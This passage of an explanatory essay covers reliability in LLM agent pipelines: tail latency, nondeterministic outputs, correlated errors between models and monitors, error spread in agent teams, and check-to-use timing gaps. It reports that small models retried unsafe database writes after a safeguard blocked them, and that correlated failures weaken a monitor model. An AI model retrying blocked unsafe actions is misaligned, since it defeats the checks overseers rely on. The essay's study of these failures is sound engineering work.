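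Aircraft and car makers sometimes need far smaller probabilities. Probabilistic worst-case timing replaces the single bound with a curve that bounds the probability of a run exceeding each time limit. Kosmidis, Quiñones and colleagues explain in *Achieving Timing Composability with Measurement-Based Probabilistic Timing Analysis* that R measured runs can support probabilities only down to 1/R. To estimate smaller ones, engineers use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that estimates rare large values from the largest ones in a sample, and can then aim for probabilities as low as one in 10^15 per hour.

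In a simple case, the tail of the curve keeps falling at a steady rate. If one call in 100 takes more than 1 second and one in 1,000 takes more than 1.2 seconds, the same trend puts one in a million above 1.8 seconds. This estimate holds only if the trend continues. A server restart that happens once in 100,000 calls and adds 30 seconds would break the trend, but a sample of a few thousand calls will probably not include one.

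The method also requires independent measurements that all follow the same distribution. Kosmidis and colleagues make this requirement more realistic by changing the hardware. Their processor cache places new data and removes old data at random, so every access has a definite probability of finding its data there. They also work out how much the programs that run in between can disturb the cache, so that a limit for one program stays valid when it joins others. In simulations, their limits were up to 25% lower than those from the usual practice of emptying the cache before each program.

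Calls to a language model rarely meet these conditions. A long answer can delay the requests behind it, so consecutive times are not independent. The kinds of request and the load also change during the day, so the times do not all follow one distribution. Molakalapalli and colleagues found that, even on an otherwise idle processor, restarting the program changed the times much more than repeating the call did, so a curve fitted to ten calls after one start would be far too narrow. Before using such a curve for the refund agent, the shop would need samples from many restarts, times of day and kinds of request, and a reason to believe that future traffic will resemble them.

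A common alternative is to choose a percentile and accept that some responses will be slower. *MLPerf Automotive* (Shojaei, Djurdjevic and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of the same name that chip suppliers and carmakers use to compare AI hardware. The test reports the 99.9th percentile of response time for driving tasks, such as detecting objects in camera pictures. It uses the 90th percentile for a Llama model that runs the car's information and entertainment system, because that task is not critical to safety.

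The choice was partly practical, because higher percentiles need more samples, and a company can finish its tests at the 99.9th in about a day rather than weeks. At 15 pictures a second, though, one late response in 1,000 means one every 67 seconds. The percentile does not show how late that response will be, or whether late responses come one at a time or in groups.

### How percentiles combine

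Suppose four stages run one after another and each exceeds its own time limit on 1% of requests. The total time can exceed the sum of the four limits only if at least one stage exceeds its limit, so this happens on at most 4% of requests, whether or not the overruns are independent. The percentage is lower if other stages sometimes finish early enough to make up the time.

The 99th percentile of the total time is not necessarily the sum of the stages' 99th percentiles. Suppose each of two stages takes 1 second on 99.1% of requests and 10 seconds on the other 0.9%. Each stage's 99th percentile is 1 second, so the sum is 2 seconds. If the slow requests never coincide, 1.8% of requests take 11 seconds, and the 99th percentile of the total is 11 seconds. If they always coincide, 0.9% of requests take 20 seconds, and the 99th percentile of the total is 2 seconds.

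To promise an outcome within eight seconds on 99% of refund requests, the shop could set limits for its four components that add up to eight seconds and allow each to exceed its limit on 0.25% of requests. Checking a 0.25% allowance takes about four times as many measurements per component as checking a 1% allowance. The measurements must also come from the connected system. The driving coach missed its deadlines because the model's timing changed once other components were running.

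Waiting for many calls in parallel is much harder. Dean and Barroso's *The Tail at Scale* considers a server that usually answers in 10 ms but takes more than a second on 1% of requests. If a user's request has to wait for answers from 100 such servers, the chance that at least one is slow is:

1 − 0.99^100 = 63%

Making each server more reliable helps only up to a point. If only one answer in 10,000 is slow but a request needs answers from 2,000 servers, almost one request in five is still slow.

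The formula assumes that the servers slow down independently. Only 1% of users' requests would be slow if all 100 servers slowed down at the same moments, but every request would be slow if no two servers were ever slow on the same one. Real systems can fall anywhere between these limits, so it is important to measure the whole system. In one Google service, the 99th percentile was 10 ms for one randomly chosen answer and 140 ms for all the answers a request needed. It was 70 ms for the fastest 95% of answers, so waiting for the slowest 5% accounted for half the delay.

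The same arithmetic applies to an AI agent that sends a question to many copies of a model and waits for every reply. The copies' delays may be more correlated than those of Google's servers, because a difficult question can lead all the copies to write long answers.

### Why the same request can get different answers

Answers can vary even at temperature zero because rounding depends on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives the same result. Adding the two 4s together first gives a total of 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

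Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reported that multiplying one row of numbers alone gave a different result for that row than multiplying it in a batch of 2,048 rows. Repeating the same large multiplication 1,000 times, however, gave exactly the same result each time. The parts of a graphics processor finish at unpredictable moments, but this is not the main reason the order of additions changes, as many developers had assumed it was.

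When a batch is large, each core of the processor can calculate whole results by itself, but a small batch would leave some cores idle. To save time, the software may then split a single sum among several cores, which changes the order of the additions. The server would give the same answers again if it received exactly the same requests from all its users in the same batches, but an individual user controls only one of those requests.

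*Detent* (2026) exactly defines the missing property, batch invariance. It describes an output as a function of the request, the random seed (the number from which a program derives its random choices), the model, the hardware and software settings, and the state of the batch. A system is batch-invariant if changing only the batch never changes the output. As with the driving coach, whether a system counts as deterministic depends on what counts as an input.

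A model call can produce different outputs even when the seed is fixed. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed makes the random draws repeatable, but differences in the arithmetic need a separate remedy. Those differences can slightly change the probabilities, so the same random draw can select a different token.

Earlier requests from other users can affect an answer even when the server handles one request at a time. If many prompts begin with the same text, such as the shop's refund policy, the server can keep its work on that text in memory after one customer's request and reuse it for later ones. Reuse changes how many tokens the server processes together, which changes the order of the arithmetic. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) isolated this effect by sending every request alone. The paper also cites a study in which changing only the serving software moved benchmark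 scores by up to 16.6 points, with this kind of reuse among the causes.

Repeatable output depends on the whole server. *Vosti* (2026) points out that arithmetic routines with a fixed order of operations cannot make output repeatable if the scheduler or the memory of earlier work gives them different inputs. Even a perfectly consistent scheduler is not enough if the routines change their order of operations.

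### When load changes both the delay and the answer

When one customer of a shared server needs repeatable answers, other customers whose requests are in the same batch can wait longer. *LLM-42* (2026) measured a server with 11 requests in progress, only one of which needed a repeatable answer. The server had to use the slower routines for the whole batch, and it produced 56% fewer tokens per second.

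Newer designs try to reduce this slowdown. *CoRun* (2026) pads the work so that the model always receives batches of a repeatable size, which lets it keep many of the faster routines. *Detent* chooses the routines before the server starts, so that the batch cannot influence the choice, and claims almost the speed of an ordinary server. *Same Request, Different Answer* notes that LMSYS ran its speed tests without reusing saved work, so the slowdown of about 34% that LMSYS reported for its own system leaves out any effect on that reuse.

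Answers also affect delays. A rounding difference that changes one token can change the rest of the answer and make it much longer. The request then stays in the batch longer, which changes the batches that other requests join and possibly their answers too.

A standard technique for reducing delays can change what a language model decides. *The Tail at Scale* describes hedged requests, in which a program sends a second copy of a slow request to another server and uses whichever answer arrives first. In a Google test that read 1,000 values from 100 servers, this cut the 99.9th percentile latency from 1,800 to 74 ms and added only 2% more requests. Using the faster answer was harmless there because both copies would return the same stored value, but if a shop sends a refund request to a language model twice, the two copies may produce different decisions. If the model's approvals tend to be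 shorter than its refusals, taking the first answer will increase the share of approvals. The shop would have to measure accuracy again with hedging switched on, even though the model and its instructions had not changed.

A deadline can have a similar effect. If difficult cases take longer, the answers that arrive on time are mostly for easy cases, and a fallback handles the cases that miss the deadline. The on-time answers may then be more accurate than the model's answers overall, even though customers with difficult cases are no better off.

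The limits for components in series also apply to a single model being both right and on time. If the refund model decides correctly on 99% of requests and answers in time on 99%, it does both on at least 98%. This is guaranteed only if both percentages were measured under the same conditions. If the shop measured accuracy at night on a quiet server and speed at noon on a busy one, the 98% is not guaranteed at either time. Because of rounding differences, a request that the model decided correctly in the night test can still get the wrong decision at noon, although average accuracy may hardly change because these differences have no obvious tendency to favour wrong answers.

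## Experiments on errors that components share or pass on

Two components in a pipeline can fail on the same request because they make the same mistake separately, or because one passes its mistake to the other. These causes need different remedies. Replacing the monitor with a different model may help if the refund agent's two models misread the same forged receipts, but not if both receive the same incomplete record. Researchers first measured shared mistakes in ordinary programs and later studied both causes in language models.

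### Programs written separately

In the 1980s, some engineers had separate teams write versions of the same program and compared their results while the system ran. On one Swedish railway, the signals turned red if two such programs disagreed. Estimates of such systems' reliability assumed that the programs failed independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

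Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. The programs decided from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and each had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further tests and compared the results with those of a reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Independent failures at the same rates would have produced about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

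About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can fail after rounding. Others checked whether three points lie on a straight line by looking only for an angle of zero, forgetting 180 degrees. Shared faults occurred in programs from both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer made several of them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

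The experiment covered one small program. Knight and Leveson conclude that separate versions help less than they would if their failures were independent, not that they are useless. Some supporters of the method criticised the work, and the two researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had described it inaccurately.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for the most critical systems, testing can't confirm that versions of a program fail independently. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 runs and their failures are independent, they should fail together once in ten billion runs, and engineers would need tens of billions of runs to check this. The question has become practical again because language models can write extra versions cheaply, and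 Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have begun to experiment with generating them this way.

### Wrong answers that language models share

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models on two public collections of multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same answer when both were wrong.

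| | Hugging Face leaderboard | Helm leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 42% | 60% |
| Expected if models chose wrong answers at random | 13% | 33% |

Random choice is a low baseline, because a tempting wrong option would also attract people who answer independently. Comparing pairs of models is more informative. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm. These figures are adjusted for the models' accuracy and, on Hugging Face, for other features such as architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, even across companies. A buyer who picks the two most accurate models may therefore get two that make similar mistakes.

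These percentages measure what two models choose when both are wrong. For a monitor that can only approve or reject, it matters more how often both are wrong on the same question, which the percentages don't measure.

Shared wrong answers can also distort tests. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, a wrong answer counted as correct whenever the grader had made the same mistake. Models less accurate than the grader scored too high, particularly those from the same company as the grader. If the shop tested its monitor against another model's decisions instead of known outcomes, the monitor could look better than it is.

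Shared errors also weaken voting among models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Fifteen independent models that were each right 75% of the time would produce a correct majority about 98% of the time.

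The paper also reports that at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, and concludes that the group "knows" the answers. That inference is weak because, if the questions had four options, 15 random guesses would include the right answer 98.7% of the time.

### 18,000 handoffs between two agents

Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how often two agents both fail on the same task. The first agent worked on a retail or financial task, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit, and handed its work to the second. An ordinary program, not a language model, checked whether each agent met its contract. The researchers recorded their predictions, sample sizes and planned analysis in advance.

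The first agent always used Mistral's 24-billion-parameter Small model. The second used the same model, a smaller one from Mistral, or Google's Gemma 3. Each pairing completed 6,000 tasks.

| Second agent's model | Both failed | Only first failed | Only second failed | Neither failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the first | 2,177 | 189 | 52 | 3,582 |
| Smaller, same company | 2,289 | 66 | 757 | 2,888 |
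| Different company | 1,987 | 289 | 225 | 3,499 |

Two copies of one model both failed on 90.0% of the tasks that at least one of them failed. They both failed on 36.3% of all tasks, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent.

The share of failures in common is a poor way to compare the three pairings. The smaller Mistral model failed on 51% of its tasks and its partner on 39%, so the two could have shared at most 77% of their failures, even if every failure of the first agent had also been a failure of the second. The researchers therefore also calculated the odds ratio:

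odds ratio = (both failed × neither failed) ÷ (only first failed × only second failed)

The measure of association equals 1 if the failures are independent. It was about 784 for two copies of one model, 131 for two models from one company and 107 for models from different companies. Using a different model therefore lowered the association considerably, but it remained strong. The prediction that using models from different companies would lower it further failed, because the difference between 131 and 107 is too small to distinguish from chance. This is consistent with the finding by Kim, Garg and colleagues that company has a small effect.

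A weaker association between two agents' failures does not necessarily make the second a better backup. When the first agent failed, the second succeeded 8% of the time if it used the same model, 3% if it used the smaller one and 13% if it used Google's. The smaller model's failures were less closely tied to the first agent's, but it failed so often that it made up for fewer of them. To choose a monitor, the shop should compare how often each candidate fails together with the first agent, which depends on the candidate's competence as well as how much it differs from that agent.

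The handoff could explain some of the overlap, since a bad result from the first agent makes the second agent's work harder. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore ran smaller tests in which agents received the same task and never saw each other's output. Two copies of the Mistral model still shared 83% to 85% of their failures, so much of the overlap can arise when agents exchange no messages.

Another test suggests that the second agent's failure rate also depends on the quality of the work it receives. The researchers replaced the first agent with xAI's Grok 4.5, which failed on 1.7% of tasks, and kept the Mistral model as the second agent. The Mistral model then failed on 5.9% of tasks, compared with 37% when it received work from a copy of itself. The kind of task had not changed, so better input is the most likely reason for the drop.

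### A guaranteed minimum from measured successes

A developer can't work out how reliable the whole pipeline is just from knowing that failures are related. In the earlier example, each of the three components succeeds on 60% of tasks and each pair succeeds together on 46.5%, so all three succeed together on at least 33%. The tasks where A and B both succeed, and those where A and C both succeed, all fall within the 60% where A succeeds. The two groups therefore overlap on at least 46.5 + 46.5 − 60 = 33% of tasks.

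Bhardwaj and colleagues automate this reasoning with linear programming, a standard method for finding the smallest or largest value of a quantity under a set of limits. Four agents can produce 16 patterns of success and failure, each with an unknown probability. These probabilities can't be negative, must add up to 1 and must match the measured success rates. Within these limits, the program finds the lowest possible probability that all four agents succeed. This requires no assumption about how failures are related, because the search covers every possible relationship.

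The measured rates are uncertain, so the program lets each one vary within a range. The ranges are wide enough that, with at least 95% confidence, every one of them contains the true rate.

The researchers applied the method to four copies of one model that worked in parallel on 717 tasks. All four succeeded on 53.3% of the tasks.

| Rates supplied to the program | Possible range if the rates were exact | Guaranteed minimum |
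|---|---|---|
| 10: each agent and each pair | 50.8% to 55.7% | 24.55% |
| 14: also each group of three | 52.7% to 53.4% | 41.16% |

The four extra rates raised the minimum by almost 17 percentage points without any new data. The minimum is still well below 53.3% because the program allows the sampling errors in all the rates to combine in the least favourable way.

Simple counting would have done better in this test, since all four agents had worked on the same tasks and a direct count supports a minimum of about 50%. The method is useful when developers have tested groups of components together but not the whole pipeline. It is practical only for short pipelines, because each added component doubles the number of patterns, and 20 components have more than a million.

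Developers also tend to watch results as they arrive and stop testing when the numbers look good, which makes ordinary confidence levels invalid. Bhardwaj and colleagues address this by adapting a method based on betting. A program starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets on each task's success, at odds that would be fair if the pipeline succeeded at exactly the required rate, say 80%. If the pipeline's chance of success never exceeds 80%, whatever happened on earlier tasks, the money has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. Reaching 20 is therefore evidence that the pipeline's success rate is above 80%, whenever developers check. In simulations at exactly 80%, the method wrongly certified the pipeline in at most 4.7% of runs.

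Such a certificate stays valid even when performance falls. The researchers fed one certified process 340 failures in a row, and it stayed certified, as designed. A shop would need a separate alarm to detect that its refund agent had got worse.

### When more data makes a guarantee less reliable

Engineers often estimate joint failures by fitting a model of how components depend on each other. A common model assumes that one hidden factor, such as task difficulty, influences all of them. Under this model, the three components above all succeed an estimated 39.2% of the time. But the measured rates are equally consistent with 33.0%, and no amount of data about single components and pairs can determine which figure is right.

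Suppose the true value is 33.0%. With few tasks, the margin of error around 39.2% is wide, and its lower end sometimes falls below 33.0%, so the stated minimum is correct in those cases. As the number of tasks grows, the margin shrinks in inverse proportion to its square root, but the gap of 6.2 percentage points stays the same, so the whole interval eventually lies above the true value.

Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated this 200 times at each sample size, with a stated confidence of 95%.

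| Tasks | Minimum correct when the fitted model is wrong | Minimum correct when the fitted model is right |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 36% | 95% |
| 500 | 7% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 96% |
| 2,000 | 1% | 94% |

The linear program's minimum was correct in every simulation. It was also lower, which is the price of not assuming a model.

### How far the handoff results extend

The models in the main test were small and failed on roughly four tasks in ten. If some tasks are too hard for any small model, two unrelated models will fail on them together, much as Knight and Leveson's programmers did. The test settings may also have contributed. Agents could write at most 160 tokens, and a Meta model in one of the additional tests returned 1,352 empty answers under these settings. Better models might therefore share a smaller or larger proportion of their failures.

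The result about companies is based on only one model from the same company and one from another. The replacement models also differed in ability, so the experiment can't separate the effect of using a different model from that of using a better or worse one. The researchers emphasised the odds ratio only after seeing the data, but they disclose this, and two copies of one model showed the strongest association on all five measures they report.

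The three authors, who work independently of any university or large laboratory, wrote both the contracts and the program that scored them. They tested the pairings one after another within about four hours, so a change at the model provider could have affected only some of them. As evidence against this, they cite a pair of agents whose model never changed and whose association stayed the same throughout.

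Other groups' results support the general finding. Besides the multiple-choice studies, Bhardwaj and colleagues cite work by McDonnell and colleagues in which three conventional machine-learning programs made joint errors 3.5 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Neither the multiple-choice studies nor the McDonnell work repeats the comparison between two copies of a language model and two different models, so the estimates of those effects still come from one campaign.

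A certificate also applies only to the models, mix of tasks and layout that the developers tested. If the shop upgrades its language model, starts selling a new kind of product or adds another reviewer, it has to repeat the measurements. Nobody has measured how quickly an old certificate becomes misleading.

### Errors planted at one stage

To study how errors spread, researchers plant one and follow it. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) put a recognisable false claim into the instructions of the first agent in a team and counted how many agents had adopted it after each message. In chains, the claim advanced one agent at a time. It can spread faster when an agent hears it from several others. If each one that repeats the claim separately has a 30% chance of convincing the agent, three together have a chance of:

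1 − 0.7³ = 66%

The three messages look like three confirmations, although they all come from the same planted claim.

The damage an error does also depends on where it enters. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) tested six kinds of agent team on questions that required several facts, planting errors either in the input that all agents shared or in one agent's input. Accuracy was lower when the error was in the shared input, for every combination of model and team. Rushby's self-checking pair has the same weakness in the part that distributes its input, and the refund agent has it in the retriever.

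The same paper proposes a way to use individual agents' responses to predict the damage. The method ranked cases well, with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.85, where 1 is a perfect ranking. It estimated the size of the damage only slightly better than a much cruder method did, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 compared with 0.27 to 0.29. Developers could use it to decide where to add a check, but not to state how reliable the result would be.

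The way a team of agents is organised affects whether an error spreads. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide for developers, gives the example of a lead agent that distributes work to several others. If the lead checks their results against independent evidence, one agent's error may not spread. If the lead sends all of them the same false premise, they will all build on it. A lead can also lose correct findings by summarising them badly.

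Experiments that plant errors can underestimate the damage if some of those errors never reach the intended point. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) therefore intercepts messages between agents and analyses only the errors that did reach it.

### When a later stage corrects an error

A later stage can repair wrong results and spoil right ones. If e is the earlier stage's error rate, c the share of wrong results that the later stage corrects, and s the share of right results that it spoils, then:

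final error rate = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × s

The later stage helps only if e × c is larger than (1 − e) × s, so a reviewer that improves a weak model's results can make a strong model's results worse. Suppose a reviewer can overrule the refund model in either direction and corrects half of its mistakes. If the model is wrong on 1% of requests, the reviewer does net harm when it spoils more than about 0.5% of the right decisions. If the model were wrong on 40% of requests, the same reviewer could spoil up to a third of the right decisions before doing net harm.

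How many errors a later stage can correct depends largely on the information it has. *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (2026) tested this by damaging messages between stages, and found that recovery depended on whether a later stage could work out the lost information from another source. For example, a language model that receives the wrong purchase date from a retriever can correct it if the model also has the receipt, but even a perfect model can't correct it if the retriever's message is the only source.

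The same paper cites experiments by Jia and colleagues (2026) in which teams with feedback loops survived many faults that made straight chains fail. They attribute this to agents in the loops being able to look up earlier messages in a shared store. This suggests that giving a reviewer the original documents and a way to request more may matter more than improving the reviewing prompt.

Agents can fail to use evidence that is available to them. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes teams of agents that forecast the outcomes of prediction markets. In one case, later stages of a chain committed to a confident probability without checking whether the earlier stages had found any substantial evidence. In another, the agents criticised each other's forecasts and abandoned a minority view. These are individual cases, so they show how correction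 can fail but not how often.

Stronger models may not solve this. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that large models reached near-total consensus and corrected almost no errors, while small models stayed more independent. It attributes this to better models writing more persuasive reasons, including for wrong conclusions. It is a position paper arguing that how models are connected matters more than how good they are, so this finding needs independent confirmation.

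### Teams compared with a single agent

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with teams on six benchmarks, in 260 combinations of model, task and layout. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and gave teams and single agents the same tools and the same total computing budget.

In the "independent" teams, agents worked alone and the system joined their outputs without comparing them. In the centralised teams, a lead agent directed the others and reviewed their work. In the decentralised teams, all the agents exchanged messages.

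| Average success rate | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | about 55% | 63% | 61% |
| Software repair | 52% | 44% | 51% | 49% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% | 33% |

Teams did well on financial analysis because agents could study company filings, news and operations separately. The steps in the Minecraft tasks had to happen in order. In one example, a single agent looked up a recipe, placed the materials and made the object in three turns. The team assigned the lookup, an inventory check and the crafting to different agents, although only the crafting needed an agent. Some of the drop in performance therefore came from using the budget on messages rather than from agents passing on errors.

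The study reports that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the text the agents produced, rather than how much more often teams fail. In an average reported in the study, single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks and independent teams on 63.0%, which is 1.18 times as often. Even a team that failed on every task would have failed only 1.87 times as often as a single agent.

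*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) proves that if an uncorrected error by any agent makes the result fail, a team of n agents fails at most n times as often as one agent. It then compares this limit with the 17.2 figure. The largest teams in the experiments had four agents, which puts the limit at 4, so 17.2 must measure something other than how many times as often a team fails as one agent.

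Error amplification also had no significant link with performance once Kim, Gu and colleagues controlled for other features of the teams. The study is therefore weak evidence about how errors multiply, though it is good evidence that splitting a sequential task among agents can reduce performance. Adding agents also tended to reduce performance when a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. This fits the calculation for reviewers, because a stronger agent makes fewer errors for others to correct and gives more right answers that they could wrongly change.

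### Failures in recorded runs

Planted errors may differ from those that arise naturally. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri and colleagues classified failures in recordings of agent teams at work. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes a version of this study with 150 tasks and five software frameworks, and *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes one with more than 1,600 recordings and seven frameworks.

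Both accounts list 14 kinds of failure in three groups. According to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), 41.8% of the failures found concerned the system's design or instructions, 36.9% concerned misunderstandings between agents, and 21.3% concerned checking the result. These percentages don't show how often a team fails. Clearer roles and better coordination were not enough to solve the problems.

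The recordings show what went wrong, but not what would have prevented it. They also come from agent teams that shared a workspace and a coordinator. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that when agents keep their information private, some of the 14 kinds of failure can't occur and new ones appear, such as never discovering that another agent has the needed ability. The classification covers only accidental failures, but researchers have shown that people can deliberately misuse combinations of models that are each safe alone.

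Automatic scoring can make errors seem to spread more than they do. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-examined an experiment in which three agents planned a trip and the researchers had given the booking agent the wrong destination. A language model acted as judge, comparing the agents' statements with the facts. When an agent reported that its teammate had named the wrong city, the judge counted the report as a false statement, so it scored an agent that had caught the error as if that agent had repeated it.

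## Experiments on checks that come too early or too late

Even when every component works correctly, a pipeline can produce a wrong result if a check happens at the wrong time. In the earlier example, the refund agent checked the account six seconds before paying, which was too early. An employee paid the refund by hand in between, so the customer received two refunds. A check can also come too late, as when a monitor recognises a bad payment after the money has gone.

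### How ordinary programs close the gap

Programmers have two standard ways to close this check-to-use gap. They can lock the record until the program has finished with it, or they can have the database check a condition and change the record in a single, indivisible step. For example, the payment tool could send the command "mark this purchase as refunded, unless it already is". If the employee and the agent both send that command at the same moment, only one succeeds, and only that one leads to a payment.

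Ordinary programs usually need a record for only a few milliseconds, so locking it causes little delay. An agent needs it for seconds, because the language model generates text between reading the record and acting on it. If the agent held a lock that long, employees couldn't update the record until the model had finished. Developers also can't easily place locks in advance when the model chooses which tools to call and in what order.

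### The gap in agents' tasks

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, built a test called TOCTOU-Bench, after the security term "time of check to time of use". It has 66 tasks in banking, travel, office work and the chat service Slack, each with at least two tool calls. They found that in 56 of the tasks, the correct sequence of calls includes one that reads something and a later one that relies on it staying the same. In most of these tasks, something could therefore change between the two calls and cause a fault, but the count doesn't show how often that happens.

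They tried three remedies, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the agent:

- Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans reduced the number of plans with the fault from 55 to 53.
- An automatic detector, which judged pairs of tools by their descriptions, found 25% of the faults in the correct sequences and 14% in the agent's own.
- Joining two calls into one tool cut the average gap in the Slack tasks from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

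With all three remedies, the share of executed runs with the fault fell from 12% to 8%, or from about eight runs to five, which could be chance. The 12% is surprisingly low, given that 55 of the 66 original plans had the fault. It may count only the runs that the automatic detector flagged, since 14% of 55 plans is about 12% of 66 runs. In that case, the true share was much higher both before and after.

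Joining the calls shortened the gap because the model no longer generated text between them. Two calls can be joined only if the second doesn't depend on the model's judgement of the first result. The refund model has to read the record before it decides, so the shop can't join that reading to the payment, but it can join a second reading to it.

### Checking again just before acting

*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-source web-browsing agents on nine pages made by the researchers and five real websites. All of these could change while an agent was choosing its next action.

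| What changed | Agents that acted wrongly |
|---|---|
| The layout, so that something else moved into the target's place | 7 of 10 |
| A value, such as a price or the number in stock | 10 of 10 |
| The validity of something, such as a one-time code | 10 of 10 |

The three agents that handled layout changes find a button through the page's code, while the others click a position on the screen. Finding the right button doesn't help if the price beside it has changed.

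The model typically needed 5 to 15 seconds for each step. Jiang and colleagues added a program to one of the agents that recorded changes to the page during that time. Just before each action, the program checked for relevant changes and, if it found any, stopped the agent and alerted the user. The agent failed in all 14 cases without this check, but took no wrong action in ten runs of each case with it. The check added less than 0.05 seconds per step and left a gap of about 0.13 seconds between the check and the action. Adding a warning about page changes to the agent's prompt made no measurable difference.

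These results cover only wrong actions, so an agent that stopped at every change would score just as well. The researchers acknowledge that adverts and other harmless updates can also stop the agent. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) tested a similar check on agents that operate a whole desktop, where the average gap was 6.51 seconds. The check took less than 0.1 seconds and caused no false alarms in 30 ordinary trials, though that is too few trials to rule out a false-alarm rate of almost 10%.

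When a check finds a change, running the model again leaves a new gap before the agent acts, during which things can change again. *One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026) compared this with other possible responses in a task where an agent had to click a moving balloon.

| Balloon's movement | Keep the original click | Run the model again | Update only the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 pixels per second | 100% | 0% | 100% |
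| 4 pixels per second | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| One jump, then still | 0% | 99% | 100% |

When the balloon moved at 2 pixels per second, the original click still hit it, but running the model again caused a miss because the second run could more than double the response time while the balloon kept moving. Updating the position took about a thousandth of a second, but Chen and Wang had to write a separate update routine for each kind of task. An update also isn't enough when the right action itself changes, as in another of their tasks, where a trading signal reversed and the agent needed a new decision.

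Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, used a small model to watch the screen while a larger one worked. The small model's answers could interrupt the larger model or cancel an outdated action. On 49 tasks with changing web pages, the success rate rose from 39.5% to 44.2%, a gain of only about two tasks, so the benefit is uncertain.

The refund agent's case is simpler. If an employee has already paid the refund, the agent must not pay it again. An ordinary program can apply that rule without running the model.

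### Letting the database check

Browsers have no general way to check a page and act on it in one step, but databases do. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested this in the widely used database PostgreSQL with 16 operations, such as deleting a file or granting someone access. In most trials, another program made a change after any separate check and just before the write. Some changes, such as withdrawing an approval, made the operation unsafe, while others, such as updating an audit record, were harmless.

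| Safeguard | Unsafe writes, share of all trials | Harmless changes that blocked the operation | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% | 0.22 ms |
| Separate check before the write | 45.5% | 0% | 0.30 ms |
| Write only if the record's version number is the same | 0% | 80% | 0.10 ms |
| Write only if the required conditions still hold | 0% | 0% | 0.19 ms |
| Lock the record, check it, then write | 0% | 0% | 0.52 ms |

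The separate check was as bad as no check because the dangerous change always came after it. When other programs changed records at random moments instead, 66% of unchecked writes were unsafe in one of the busiest tests, while the separate check never allowed more than 0.2% in any test. A gap of a fraction of a millisecond between the check and the write therefore rarely leads to unsafe writes by chance, but only an indivisible operation or a lock rules them out.

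A version number goes up with every change to a record, so it doesn't show whether an approval was withdrawn or an audit note was added. Checking the actual conditions avoids this problem, but only if developers list the right ones. Zheng and colleagues tried five hazards that their conditions didn't cover, and the database allowed the unsafe operation every time. In one, a program started using a file just before the agent deleted it, and the database recorded that use in a table the condition didn't check. Adding the table to the condition wasn't enough when the two operations overlapped. Requiring both programs to lock the file's record first solved the problem and raised the median time from 2.10 to 2.31 ms. The shop would face the same problem if employees recorded their refunds in a separate ledger.

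The experiment also showed that the model shouldn't supply the facts for the check. When the language model reported which version of the record it had read, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, because the models sometimes gave a wrong version number that happened to match the new version. When the surrounding software kept the version number instead, there were no unsafe writes.

An agent may retry an unsafe operation after being blocked. When the software told the models only that the version had changed, and gave them a possibly outdated copy of the record, they retried after 48.2% of blocks. When it named the failed condition and the current value, they retried after 1.6% of blocks. All four models tested were small, so larger ones may behave differently.

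### Approvals that expire

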